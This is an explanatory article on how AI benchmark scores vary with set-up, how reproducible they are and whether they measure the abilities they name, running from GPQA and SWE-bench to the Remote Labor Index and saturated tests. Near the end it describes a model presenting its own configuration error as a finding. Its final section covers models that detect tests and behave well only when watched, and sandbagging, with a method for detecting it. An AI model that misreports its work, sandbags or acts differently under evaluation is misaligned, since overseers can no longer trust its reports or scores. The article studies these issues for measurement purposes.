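GPQA Diamond leaves testers few choices because the questions and their four options are fixed. But the four public harnesses described at the start all use different prompt wordings, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. To measure the effect of such differences, Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with various prompts and temperatures, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences in score are not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the test was repeated without changing the set-up. Epoch AI also found that the scores developers publish for GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs.

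Those results don't rule out a real effect of two or three points. But if one tester publishes 76% and another 79%, the gap alone is no reason to distrust either.

### Agents, interfaces and tools

On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair software, the scaffold matters much more. According to Epoch AI, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large, because when Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times, its best and worst scores were at most 6 points apart.

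Small improvements to a scaffold add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any step is wrong. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 67% of such tasks. If a better scaffold raises the per-step rate to 99%, the agent will complete 82%.

The programming interface that connects the tester to the model can also affect the score. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its Responses interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a gap of 23 points on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most companies support. One possible reason is that some interfaces discard the reasoning a model wrote before its last action, so the model has to plan again at every step.

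Tools can matter on question-and-answer tests too. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reran four benchmarks. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% on a set of materials-science questions with tools and 38% without. Changing the prompt raised or lowered scores by 5 to 9 points, depending on the type of task.

The benchmark's own paper, *MatSciBench* (2025), reports much smaller effects for some other models. Tools raised Kimi K2's score from 68.8% to 69.5% and left GPT-4.1 at about 68.4%. Most of o4-mini's 36-point drop therefore probably did not come from calculations that a model can't do unaided. Removing one part of a pipeline can easily break another, and the researchers' set-up may have relied on the tool in some other way, for example through a prompt that told the model to run code.

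When agents have web access, testers block some websites so that the agents can't look up the answers. If two testers block different sites, their agents take slightly different tests.

### The company that runs the model

Epoch AI also ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, four times each, without changing anything else. The scores differed between hosts for every model. (OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, donated the credits for the tests on its platform.) Epoch AI found several causes:

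- Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived at once.
- Some sent back replies that were empty or cut off, or had a lower length limit than they advertised. The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA Diamond properly, and several hosts don't allow that many.
- Amazon's Bedrock service did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

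Hosts had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3. This is a problem for independent testers, who want to publish scores soon after a model's release, when the hosts' software is least reliable. The developer's own service is the obvious reference, but it often has weaker data security guarantees, so testers who want to keep their questions private may avoid it.

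The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to compare some early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap. This is a good way to find a faulty host, but it makes the tester's result less independent. A tester whose score is 10 points below the developer's will look for a mistake, while one who gets the same score probably won't, even if both scores are wrong.

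### Missing replies and extra attempts

Testers also differ in how they count replies that are cut off. Suppose a model answers the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and 20 replies hit the length limit. It gets 144 of the other 178 right. A tester who marks the 20 cut-off replies wrong would report 73% (144 of 198), while one who excludes them would report 81% (144 of 178). If a tester set a higher limit that let the model finish those replies and get 8 of them right, the score would be 77% (152 of 198).

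| What the tester does with the 20 questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Raises the limit and runs them again | 152/198 = 76.8% |
| Counts them as failures | 144/198 = 72.7% |
| Leaves them out | 144/178 = 80.9% |

Leaving out questions whose replies ran too long to finish raises the score, because models tend to write their longest replies to the hardest questions. Random errors, such as server crashes, don't bias the score if the tester leaves out the affected questions. But if the tester counts those questions as failures, a 5% error rate lowers a score of 80% to 76%.

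Sometimes the tester can't run part of the benchmark. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 334 of those 477, or 70%, could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

The number of attempts can affect the score more than any of these factors. For an inconsistent model such as Qwen 3.8 27B, single-run accuracy and pass@20 differ widely, and a developer could publish either figure as the model's score.

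### Published scores and reruns

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported scores that could be compared on the same measure, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these 94 gaps are probably due to chance, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error. On a test with 30 problems, two more right answers are enough to exceed it.

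Even the scores within one table may come from different set-ups. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. The developer had rerun the competing models under the same set-up as its own model in only eight of them. This count may contain some errors because language models classified the reports, although a program checked that their quotations were genuine.

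Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat published experiments with OpenAI's models. Of 85 papers from two software-engineering conferences in 2024, 69 used those models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and only five of those were usable. The researchers ran each of the five up to 30 times, sometimes repeating only part of the original study, and judged two partly reproducible and three not reproducible. The other 64 papers were not rerun, so they should not be counted as failed reruns.

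The five studies show several ways in which a rerun can turn out:

| Result | Published | 95% range of the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 translating programs from Python, success rate | 79.9% | 45.6% to 55.3% |
| GPT-4 translating programs from Go, success rate | 85.5% | 50.1% to 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 summarising Python code with a new prompting method, quality score | 16.4 | 14.5 to 15.5 |
| GPT-3.5 detecting security flaws, precision | 75.2% | 53.1% to 81.5% |
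| A tool that analyses Hadoop log files, one of its scores | 0.953 | 0.952 to 0.953 |

The translation scores fell by about 30 points. The original paper named the model only as GPT-4, and Angermeir and colleagues had to build their own environment for running the translated programs. A difference in either the model or the environment could explain the drop.

For code summaries, the new prompting method beat the standard one in the original study but did worse than it on Python and PHP in the rerun. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that their rerun used a newer version of GPT-3.5 that needs different prompts.

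The precision for security flaws counts as reproduced, but the reruns varied so much that a published figure of 55% would also have counted as reproduced. The evidence is much stronger for the log-analysis tool. The published value was within the range of the reruns for 25 of its 32 results, and most of the others were just outside it.

The standard for "fully reproduced" is also strict. Even if the log-analysis study had been perfectly repeatable and its 32 results were independent, each would have had a 5% chance of falling outside a 95% range, so the chance of all 32 falling inside would be 0.95³², or about 19%.

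Reruns also fail for reasons unrelated to language models. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (Muttakin, 2026) examined 100 sets of code and data from ten years of one of the same conferences. Only 40 could run, and 14 of those gave the original results. Angermeir and colleagues ran into many of the usual problems, such as missing files and unstated versions of software libraries.

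Other evidence on developers' own scores is mixed. Retesting largely confirms them on GPQA Diamond, but the gains reported for the Open-RS maths models, described earlier, largely disappeared over repeated runs.

### Retired and updated models

Commercial models pose their own obstacle because their developers withdraw them. Five of the 18 papers that had seemed complete relied at least partly on models that OpenAI had retired, so outsiders cannot repeat those experiments exactly, however well they are documented.

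A model can also change while its name stays the same. Developers often offer both a general name, such as "gpt-4", and dated versions, such as "gpt-4-0613". The general name may refer to a different version next year, so a paper that gives only that name doesn't identify the model. The code for ten of the 18 papers did not specify the version. Of all 85 papers, eight did not name the model, and only 29 gave the temperature. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect the output of a dated version, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has established how well it keeps this promise.

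Testers can keep an exact copy of an open-weight model, although they still have to run it correctly. For commercial models, the best substitute is a complete record of the replies. Outsiders can then score those replies again after the developer has retired the model, even though they can't generate new ones.

### What testers should report

NIST's guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, still appears to be a draft. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's page calls it an initial public draft, and the International Network's July 2026 guide links to that version.

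In the initial public draft of AI 800-2, NIST asks testers to document their settings, estimate the uncertainty and limit their claims to what the results support. It also suggests that they consider publishing the result for each item along with the total, and it lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST should treat repeated runs as a basic requirement.

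The International Network's guide gives more detailed advice on record-keeping. Testers should record the model version, the hosting company, the prompt templates, the marking rules, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort. They should also state how many times they ran each item, how they combined the results, and whether the model's safeguards were on. The Network wants them to keep the complete replies of the model and any model grader, along with the commit hash that identifies the exact version of the test software. The guide mainly covers question-and-answer tests and refers readers elsewhere for testing agents.

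A companion post from Canada, the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, adds that evaluators should explain why they ran the test and disclose any relationship with the developer. It also recommends that they hold back part of the test set to limit contamination, and withhold details that could help someone misuse a model.

Current practice falls far short of these standards. In the results that Reuel and colleagues collected, 93.9% of entries omitted the temperature and 95.6% omitted the maximum length of a reply. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside tester had reported results. On average, the outside testers' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed for a rerun, and the developers' entries contained none. Some of the collected results came from leaderboards, so some testers may have published their settings where the researchers'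 software did not read them.

### The same settings or the best ones

If every model gets the same prompt, tools and length limit, a difference in scores is easier to attribute to the models. But identical settings can favour one model. According to MiniMax, its model would have scored 23 points lower on τ-bench if a tester had used the standard interface for every model. Testers can instead look for the settings under which each model performs best.

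The two approaches can give opposite rankings, as this invented example shows:

| | Shared scaffold | Best scaffold for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 70% | 73% |
| Model Q | 62% | 77% |

P is the better choice for a company that must fit its next model into an existing system similar to the shared scaffold, but Q is better if the company can adopt a new scaffold. Someone who wants to know how dangerous Q could be when skilled people use it also needs the 77% score, because the 62% score understates what Q can do.

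Scores are harder to compare fairly when each model is tested with its best settings, because they depend partly on how much effort the tester put into finding those settings. A developer has an incentive to spend more time tuning its own model than its competitors'. Tuning also inflates scores if the tester chooses settings by their results on the final test. In Epoch AI's experiment with gpt-oss, a tester could have reported only the prompt and temperature that gave 80%, although there was no good evidence that this combination was better than the others.

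The International Network proposes using the same marking rules for every model, but letting the prompts and settings vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do. To prevent inflated scores, it recommends that testers choose the settings on one part of the benchmark and calculate the final score on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test.

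On a small benchmark, this leaves few questions for the final score. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, of which between 40 and 59 would remain. With 50 questions and an accuracy of 77%, the 95% interval would be about 12 points either way, twice as wide as with all 198. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of items matters more. For GPQA Diamond, a tester could tune on other science questions and keep all 198 for the final test.

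For most comparisons, the most useful report would give both scores, with the same limit on tuning time and cost for every model. If the tester can produce only one, it should be the one that matches the claim being made. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* goes further and recommends publishing the range of scores across reasonable set-ups, so that readers can see whether one model still leads when the prompt or tools change.

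### A minimum report for one score

The table applies a minimum list to GPT-4's score of 79.9% for translating programs from Python. The right-hand column lists what a tester would need to know about that score and what Angermeir and colleagues found missing.

| What to report | For the 79.9% |
|---|---|
| Model version, host and date | The paper named only GPT-4. For the rerun, the researchers chose gpt-4-0613. |
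| Items, including any left out | Which Python programs from the CodeNet collection GPT-4 had to translate, and into which languages |
| Prompt, tools and scaffold | The exact instructions, and whether GPT-4 could run its translation before submitting it |
| Settings | Temperature and the length limit for replies |
| Marking | What counts as a successful translation. The paper gave the versions of the programming languages but did not supply a ready-made environment. |
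| Failed requests | Whether a translation that was cut off counted as wrong |
| Runs and uncertainty | How many runs the average includes, and its confidence interval |
| Replies and marks | Every translation, with its result |
| Ties to the developer | Any funding or free access from OpenAI |

Running GPT-4's original saved translations in the new environment could help to explain the 28-point gap between the published score and the middle of the reruns. If about 80% of them still worked, the environment would be an unlikely cause, and the tester could look for a change in the model or its settings. If only about half worked, the new environment would probably be the cause.

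## Whether a benchmark measures the ability it names

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a benchmark score even when the score is easy to reproduce and the answer key has no mistakes. Developers often cite results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as evidence that a model can reason mathematically. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so the claim depends on how well success on the problems indicates that ability. Psychologists have dealt with this difficulty since the 1950s in tests of traits such as personality, and they use several kinds of evidence to judge construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the trait it is supposed to measure.

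### Five checks on one maths test

An invented problem in the style of GSM8K reads: "A bakery sells 24 rolls in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at $2 each. How much money does it take in?" The answer is $72. The table shows how a tester could check whether such problems measure mathematical reasoning.

| Kind of validity | Meaning | A check for GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover all the important parts of the ability | List the parts of mathematical reasoning and see which ones are missing. GSM8K has no proofs, for example. |
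| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same ability | See whether models that do well on GSM8K also do well on other maths tests |
| Discriminant | Scores agree less with tests of different abilities | See whether the correlation with a reading or history test is clearly lower |
| Predictive | Scores predict later performance | See whether models with higher scores make fewer mistakes when they check invoices |
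| Ecological | The test resembles the conditions of real use | Compare the problems with real requests, which may lack a number or include irrelevant ones |

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as a worked example. GSM8K's makers attribute its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic. A model that gets a problem wrong may have misread a phrase such as "half as many", left out a step or multiplied badly, and it scores zero in each case. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator. *Measuring what Matters* proposes changing the benchmark so that models answer with an expression, such as (24 + 12) × 2, and the marking program works it out. The paper also suggests rating how much each problem depends on each skill.

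They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on school maths questions, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are less convinced by claims that it measures logical reasoning in general.

Correlations alone may not show what a test measures. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that a theory of the ability is also needed. This theory takes the form of a nomological network, a set of claims about how the ability relates to other abilities and to things people can observe. A theory of mathematical reasoning might predict that adding steps to the bakery problem makes it harder, while changing the bakery to a bookshop makes no difference. If the bookshop version lowers a model's score, either the theory is wrong or the model was relying on something other than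 reasoning. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites studies in which such changes of name shifted scores a lot. A company that only wants to predict how well a model will check its invoices doesn't need the theory if its predictions are accurate.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also examined how often benchmark makers deal with these questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that didn't fit, such as those that measured only speed, which left 522. Its F1 score was 84% on 50 papers that people had also screened. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522 papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially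 changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers based on it.

| Finding | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| At least some items were chosen because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| The tasks are complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
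| At least some of the marking is by exact match | 81.3% |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The paper compares the benchmark with others of a similar kind | 35.2% |
| The paper compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that experts disagree about what the term covers, as they do with "harmlessness". So about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition, 37% had a contested one and 22% had none.

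The 53.4% figure is generous because the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence. Some papers qualified because their authors suggested that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier tests did.

The reviewers didn't always agree with each other either. Two of them independently reviewed each of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a version of kappa that treats every possible answer as equally likely by chance. A kappa of 0.52 means that the reviewers gave the same answer for 76% of the papers on a yes-or-no question, or 64% on a question with four possible answers. Since 0.52 is an average over 30 questions, some of the percentages in the table are probably more reliable than others. For example, it is easier to check whether a paper contains a statistical test than whether experts dispute a definition.

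Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The first is to define the ability precisely and, if it has several parts, to measure each part separately. The second is to keep other skills from affecting the score. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks require replies in a structured format such as JSON, which is difficult for some models. A tester can measure formatting skill separately, or let the model try again when only the format is wrong.

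They also want makers to choose items that represent the whole range of tasks. AIME, a maths competition that doesn't allow calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score may not predict how a model handles larger ones. Makers who reuse an old dataset should report its weaknesses and compare scores on the old and new versions. The remaining recommendations are to prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors and justify the claim of validity. Analysing the errors is a practical way to test validity, because if most failures on a reasoning benchmark are formatting mistakes, it is not measuring reasoning.

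The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the percentages may not apply to the benchmarks developers quote today. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, as they often do. Epoch AI now reviews individual benchmarks and publishes a verdict on each. In one batch from October 2026, it approved one benchmark, judged three flawed and found too little information to judge another four.

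### Why scores on different tests rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. This makes convergent validity easy to show but discriminant validity hard to show. If GSM8K scores correlated at 0.90 with another maths test and at 0.85 with a law exam, the maths tests might be measuring something much broader than mathematics.

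Social scientists explain such patterns with latent factors, which are abilities that nobody observes but that affect several scores at once. In the simplest version,

score on a test = average score + loading × ability + error

The loading is how strongly the test depends on the ability, and the error includes noise and anything specific to that test. Software finds the loadings and abilities that best reproduce the correlations between tests.

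Computer scientists usually start from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its number of parameters, its training data and the computation used to train it. If larger models are better at everything, all scores will rise together whether or not the tests share an ability. Six invented models show the problem:

| Parameters | Model trained on more maths | Model trained on more law |
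|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | maths 45, law 35 | maths 35, law 45 |
| 70 billion | maths 65, law 55 | maths 55, law 65 |
| 400 billion | maths 85, law 75 | maths 75, law 85 |

Maths and law scores have a correlation of 0.83 across the six models, but this comes entirely from differences in model size. At each size, the model that is better at maths is worse at law, so the correlation is not strong evidence of a general ability.

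Kearns, one of the researchers behind the review of 445 benchmarks, argues in a master's thesis that both approaches make a version of this mistake. Latent-factor models don't account for model size, so the main "ability" they find largely reflects the number of parameters. A newer kind of scaling law compresses benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict other scores. The compression treats every difference between scores as real, so the numbers include noise and predict scores on unfamiliar tests less well.

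Kearns combines the two in what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. In simplified form,

ability = effect of size + whatever size doesn't explain

score = combination of abilities + error

For the six models above, this would separate the effect of size from the difference between maths and law. Kearns fitted all three kinds of statistical model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores for open language models. The combined model fitted better than the latent-factor model on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. The combined model also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than the scaling-law model.

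The method requires each model's size, which the developers of leading commercial models seldom publish. Models also differ for reasons other than size, since a recent small model can outscore an older large one. Hardy (2026) tries to separate size from improvements in training, and also estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the benchmark, the model's architecture, and how people deployed and tested the model. Neither method can identify which abilities it has found. A factor that mostly affects maths tests could reflect reasoning or the amount of maths in the models' training data.

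Another option is to measure the shared trend directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale, using a statistical model that *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compares to those used for individual test items. But a single scale hides differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall. On software benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The gaps are small, but a company choosing a coding assistant would have done better to look at the software scores.

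### Code that a maintainer would accept

The most direct test of a benchmark's predictive validity is to compare its scores with results on real work. Several recent benchmarks try to get closer to such work. Most programming benchmarks give complete instructions of a kind that colleagues rarely write for each other. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from another benchmark that lists which functions to build, which to leave out and how fast the program must run.

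For FrontierCode 2.0, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote criteria for whether a change is good enough to merge. Some of the criteria aren't in the instructions, but a careful programmer would infer them. For example, if the request describes a bug that also occurs in a related part of the code, the model has to fix it in both places. It should also reuse existing code where possible and write tests that would catch a real mistake.

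The new version has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1, and it spreads the models out much more:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Kimi K3 scored about four-fifths as much as Opus 5.5 on the older version and about two-fifths as much on the newer one. Anyone deciding whether a cheaper model was nearly as good would have reached a different conclusion from the older scores than from the newer ones. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

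A score of 49.1% is a weighted average of the criteria, with zero for any change that fails an essential one, so it isn't the share of changes that maintainers would merge. The criteria may also be stricter than real maintainers. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, partly because reviewers kept finding overlooked cases in the originals. Some human-written code that maintainers merged might therefore fail the benchmark. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so outside checks would be valuable. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* gives the previous version the verdict "Not enough info".

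### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. People compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the 95% interval around 41.3% extends about 6 points either way, so chance can't explain the rise.

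Better models are only part of the reason for it, however, because the Center for AI Safety also improved the scaffold for the tests of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Agents got a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

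Comparing results over time also requires judging them by the same standard. The Center built an automatic judge and adjusted it to match people's overall verdict on four earlier models. People had passed 3.3% of those models' projects. On newer models, the judge passed far more projects than people did, 17.9% compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models almost correctly, so it could track relative progress.

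One of GPT-5.5's projects helps explain the errors. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. To notice that the picture wasn't based on the model, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which is the kind of work the agents themselves are bad at.

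The index also shows that a measure can work in one field and fail in another. Researchers often summarise a model's coding ability as a time horizon, the length of the longest task it can reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. On the freelance projects, however, models did no worse on work that had taken professionals longer. They still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

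### Work at a research group

Epoch AI reports that in October 2026 it had six models each attempt 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to planning research. The models had their own workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. They had one attempt at each task, without help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Yet a manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for replies so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. It had met most of the criteria, so its score alone would not have shown that the experiment's conclusion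 was wrong.

Epoch AI repeated the comparison in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for employees.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the freelance scores. If GPT-6 Astra had a 21% chance of producing acceptable work on each of 11 independent tasks, it would fail all of them about 7% of the time. Epoch's tasks also require more knowledge of the organisation than a freelance project with a written brief. But 11 tasks from one research group are weak evidence about office work in general, and Epoch's own staff set the standard.

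### Do benchmarks flatter models or sell them short?

Benchmark scores probably overstate what models can do at work. Testers prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and these tend to be clearly defined, which is where models do best. Real work also includes finding out what the client wants and noticing that an experiment has gone wrong, and a high score on small, self-contained problems is little evidence that a model can do either.

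Developers also optimise for the tests, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a student for the SAT. This can happen without leaked questions or bad intentions. If a developer tries 50 training methods and keeps the ones that raise the GSM8K score, the final model will be tuned more to GSM8K than to mathematics in general. Bean and colleagues regard this gradual selection as a form of contamination. Developers can also choose which results to publish, and Kearns cites a study that found selective reporting had distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena.

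Other features of benchmarks push scores below what a model can do, including faulty items, rigid marking, a poor scaffold, a small budget or a lack of the right software. The Center for AI Safety gave its agents more time and better tools because a weak set-up would have understated what they could do.

The choice of tasks can have the same effect. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and staff now partly automate that work. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models had failed. Both choices make sense for measuring progress, but the resulting scores measure performance on work that is still hard for models, not on a typical day's work.

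A model with a low score can also be useful, because the score doesn't measure how long its mistakes take to fix. Suppose a report takes an analyst eight hours to write, and a model's draft fails the test. If checking and repairing the draft takes three hours, the analyst saves five. If the mistakes are hard to find and the same work takes nine hours, the analyst loses an hour by using the draft.

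100% isn't always the right score to compare against, either. On the Remote Labor Index, a second professional as skilled as the first would sometimes produce slightly worse work, and so would score below 100%. Without that person's score, readers can't tell how far 41.3% is from the human level.

The evidence so far suggests that benchmark scores overstate what models can do when they are used to claim that a model can replace an employee. GPT-6 Astra is almost perfect on several difficult tests but still couldn't complete Epoch's tasks to an acceptable standard. Scores are more likely to understate ability when they are used to claim that models can't do some kind of work, particularly if the scores are more than a few months old. A reader who took the 2.5% from October 2025 as a lasting limit on freelance work would have been badly wrong a year later.

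### When a test becomes too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. FrontierMath's hardest tier has about 50 problems, so a model that scores 98% has missed about one. A model with a perfect score might be slightly better than one that narrowly missed it, far better, or luckier.

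Saturation also weakens predictive validity. If five models all score between 97% and 99%, the differences are mostly noise and can't be used to predict which model will do best at work, even if the test predicted this very well when scores ranged from 20% to 80%. The usual remedy is a harder version, as with FrontierCode, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

Some tests can be made harder. Epoch AI has models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, to measure how well they handle long tasks. GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the highest, where top human players win an estimated 85%.

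Because the game is almost ten years old, models might win by remembering advice from the web. The researchers also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's highest difficulty, where top players win about 95%. That difficulty is easier than the original's, but relative to top players, the model did at least as well on the sequel as on the original, so memory is unlikely to fully explain its wins. Few benchmarks include this kind of check on discriminant validity.

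### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. This matters most in safety tests, where a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will get a misleadingly good score. It can also affect tests of ability if a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses patterns in the marks to look for sandbagging. It uses a statistical model to predict which items a language model of a given ability should pass, so one that fails many easy items but passes hard ones stands out. Sandbagging that produces a more natural pattern of failures would be harder to detect. The marks alone also can't show whether a language model would behave the same way outside the test.
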